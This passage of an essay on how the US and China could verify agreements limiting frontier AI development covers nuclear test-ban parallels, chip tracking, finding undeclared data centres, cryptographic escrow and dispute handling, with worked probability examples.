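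Researchers outside government have gone further. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US–Chinese paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) on how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. The paper treats verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure as complementary. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, and cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong similarly argues for tests that third parties can repeat and for cryptographic proofs that keep weights and data private.

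Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers also asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Asking for these tools is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to let in a rival's inspector.

### Do better checks expose more secrets?

A sceptical August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, begins with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the US wanted seven. The treaty they signed didn't cover underground tests.

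Scientists could calculate the chance that three or seven visits a year would catch a secret test, but only a government could decide how much risk to accept. Suppose seismologists recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, and five of them were secret tests. Three random visits would have a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance.

According to the article, AI worsens the tradeoff between transparency and security. If the owner of a data centre hides sensitive details, the rival is left with doubts, which domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps to catch cheats, but it also lets a country infer more from the data it legitimately collects. Routine compliance reports, for instance, might reveal how often a lab runs experiments. Future AI systems might also infer more from the same data than current ones can.

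To limit this, the article proposes making monitoring "filterable", meaning that the inspected party can verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. It treats the possibility of achieving this against a hostile state as conjecture.

Supporters of verification reply, as Lawfare does, that privacy-preserving computation can provide an answer without revealing the secret data behind it. This is a good reply for the inspector itself, whose monthly verdict carries only a bit or two of information. It is weaker for the other evidence the rival needs to believe that the right agent is in control. Chip inventories, power readings and traffic records reveal something about the country's computing capacity even if every file stays secret.

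Drawing on the history of three kinds of nuclear agreement, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes instead that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear powers managed. To prepare, governments would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also have to build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly if they later wanted to. An incomplete system would expose fewer secrets at first, which partly answers the sceptics, but it would be a weak basis for an immediate pause.

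Neither reply removes the need for political judgement. The accuracy condition for Labs A and B gives an exact limit on the miss rate, but only after someone has decided how much a successful cheat would gain. Two ministries in the same government could easily disagree about that by a factor of ten. The *War on the Rocks* article also warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to let anyone monitor it, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that this obstacle is real.

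### Finding a cluster that nobody declared

A state can hide a data centre more easily than a company can, because it can put the site on a military base, classify the records and prosecute anyone who talks about it. A company has to hide a secret data centre from its own government as well as from its rival.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the cluster would need about 16,000 chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit in the labs' draft plan, in six months. For a country that declared a million chips, this would be only 1.6% of them, so a small error in the inventory could conceal a forbidden run.

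*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, while distributed training could spread a run over many ordinary-looking sites. Tracking must start with a reliable count of chips, which is harder to get when chips are smuggled. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that computers containing its chips were probably being smuggled, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

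Baker and colleagues list other ways to look for hidden sites. Inspectors can study satellite and infrared images, or check a building's plans for concealed rooms during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Companies that sell cooling equipment and other data-centre parts may have useful records. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies may also reveal hidden sites.

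Monitoring devices on declared chips can't detect an undeclared cluster, so methods that rely on people matter most here. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have an independent 50% chance of revealing a hidden cluster. A cheat then escapes all three 12.5% of the time, which is low enough for a deal in which a lone cheat wins up to about 15. But a government that keeps its staff loyal and isolated weakens all three methods at once. If the methods always succeed or fail together, the cheat escapes half the time, which is too often for even the mildest deal. A joint inspector can't improve these odds because it judges only what the parties bring to it.

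### No neutral chip, no court

No chip maker is neutral between the US and China. Anews reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A Chinese agent built for such hardware might need adapting to run on an American machine, and the Chinese government would then have to trust an enclave made by an American company.

Export controls also limit where the inspection can take place. In November, the US further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries' data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A neutral site in a third country might therefore need an exemption to run a Chinese agent on leading American chips. Export controls could also make it harder to build the inspector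 together, because Beijing has proposed restricting exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack, and an inspector good enough to test other models for that ability might well have it.

Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing the circuits with the published design. This applies the UK–Norway method of random selection on a much smaller physical scale. It requires the chip maker to disclose its design, and if the maker refuses, the governments would have to rely instead on chips from several suppliers or a jointly guarded site.

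No court can force a state to open its records after a suspicious verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a partial substitute called cryptographic escrow. Each state encrypts a full account of its activities at the start and hands over the encrypted version. It later reveals selected parts, and can't change the account in the meantime. A state can still refuse to reveal anything, but Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation efforts can treat such a refusal as a sign of guilt, and that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a breach.

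Someone also has to investigate disputes. Baker and colleagues think a state would more easily trust a third party than a rival's officials, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire people from other countries to conduct interviews. If the governments dispute the AI inspector's verdict, they could have both a bilateral team and a neutral one repeat the run, though this would expose the agent to more people.

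The gains from cheating may be larger too. If a government believes that winning the race would bring lasting military dominance, it needs an inspector with a miss rate of 1.8% or far less, as in the bottom rows of the accuracy table. False alarms are also more dangerous between nuclear powers than between companies, because one country might respond to a "fail" by preparing for a confrontation. A government could use the incident channel agreed in September to ask about a "fail" privately before announcing a breach.

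The US and China could start with a deal that leaves less to gain from cheating. The *War on the Rocks* article considers an agreement that lets each country start large training runs if it declares them in advance and allows monitoring. A country that hid a run would gain some surprise, but its rival would have kept working and wouldn't have lost six months. The inspector would also have an easier job, because it could compare declarations with evidence of what had already happened rather than predict what an agent would do.
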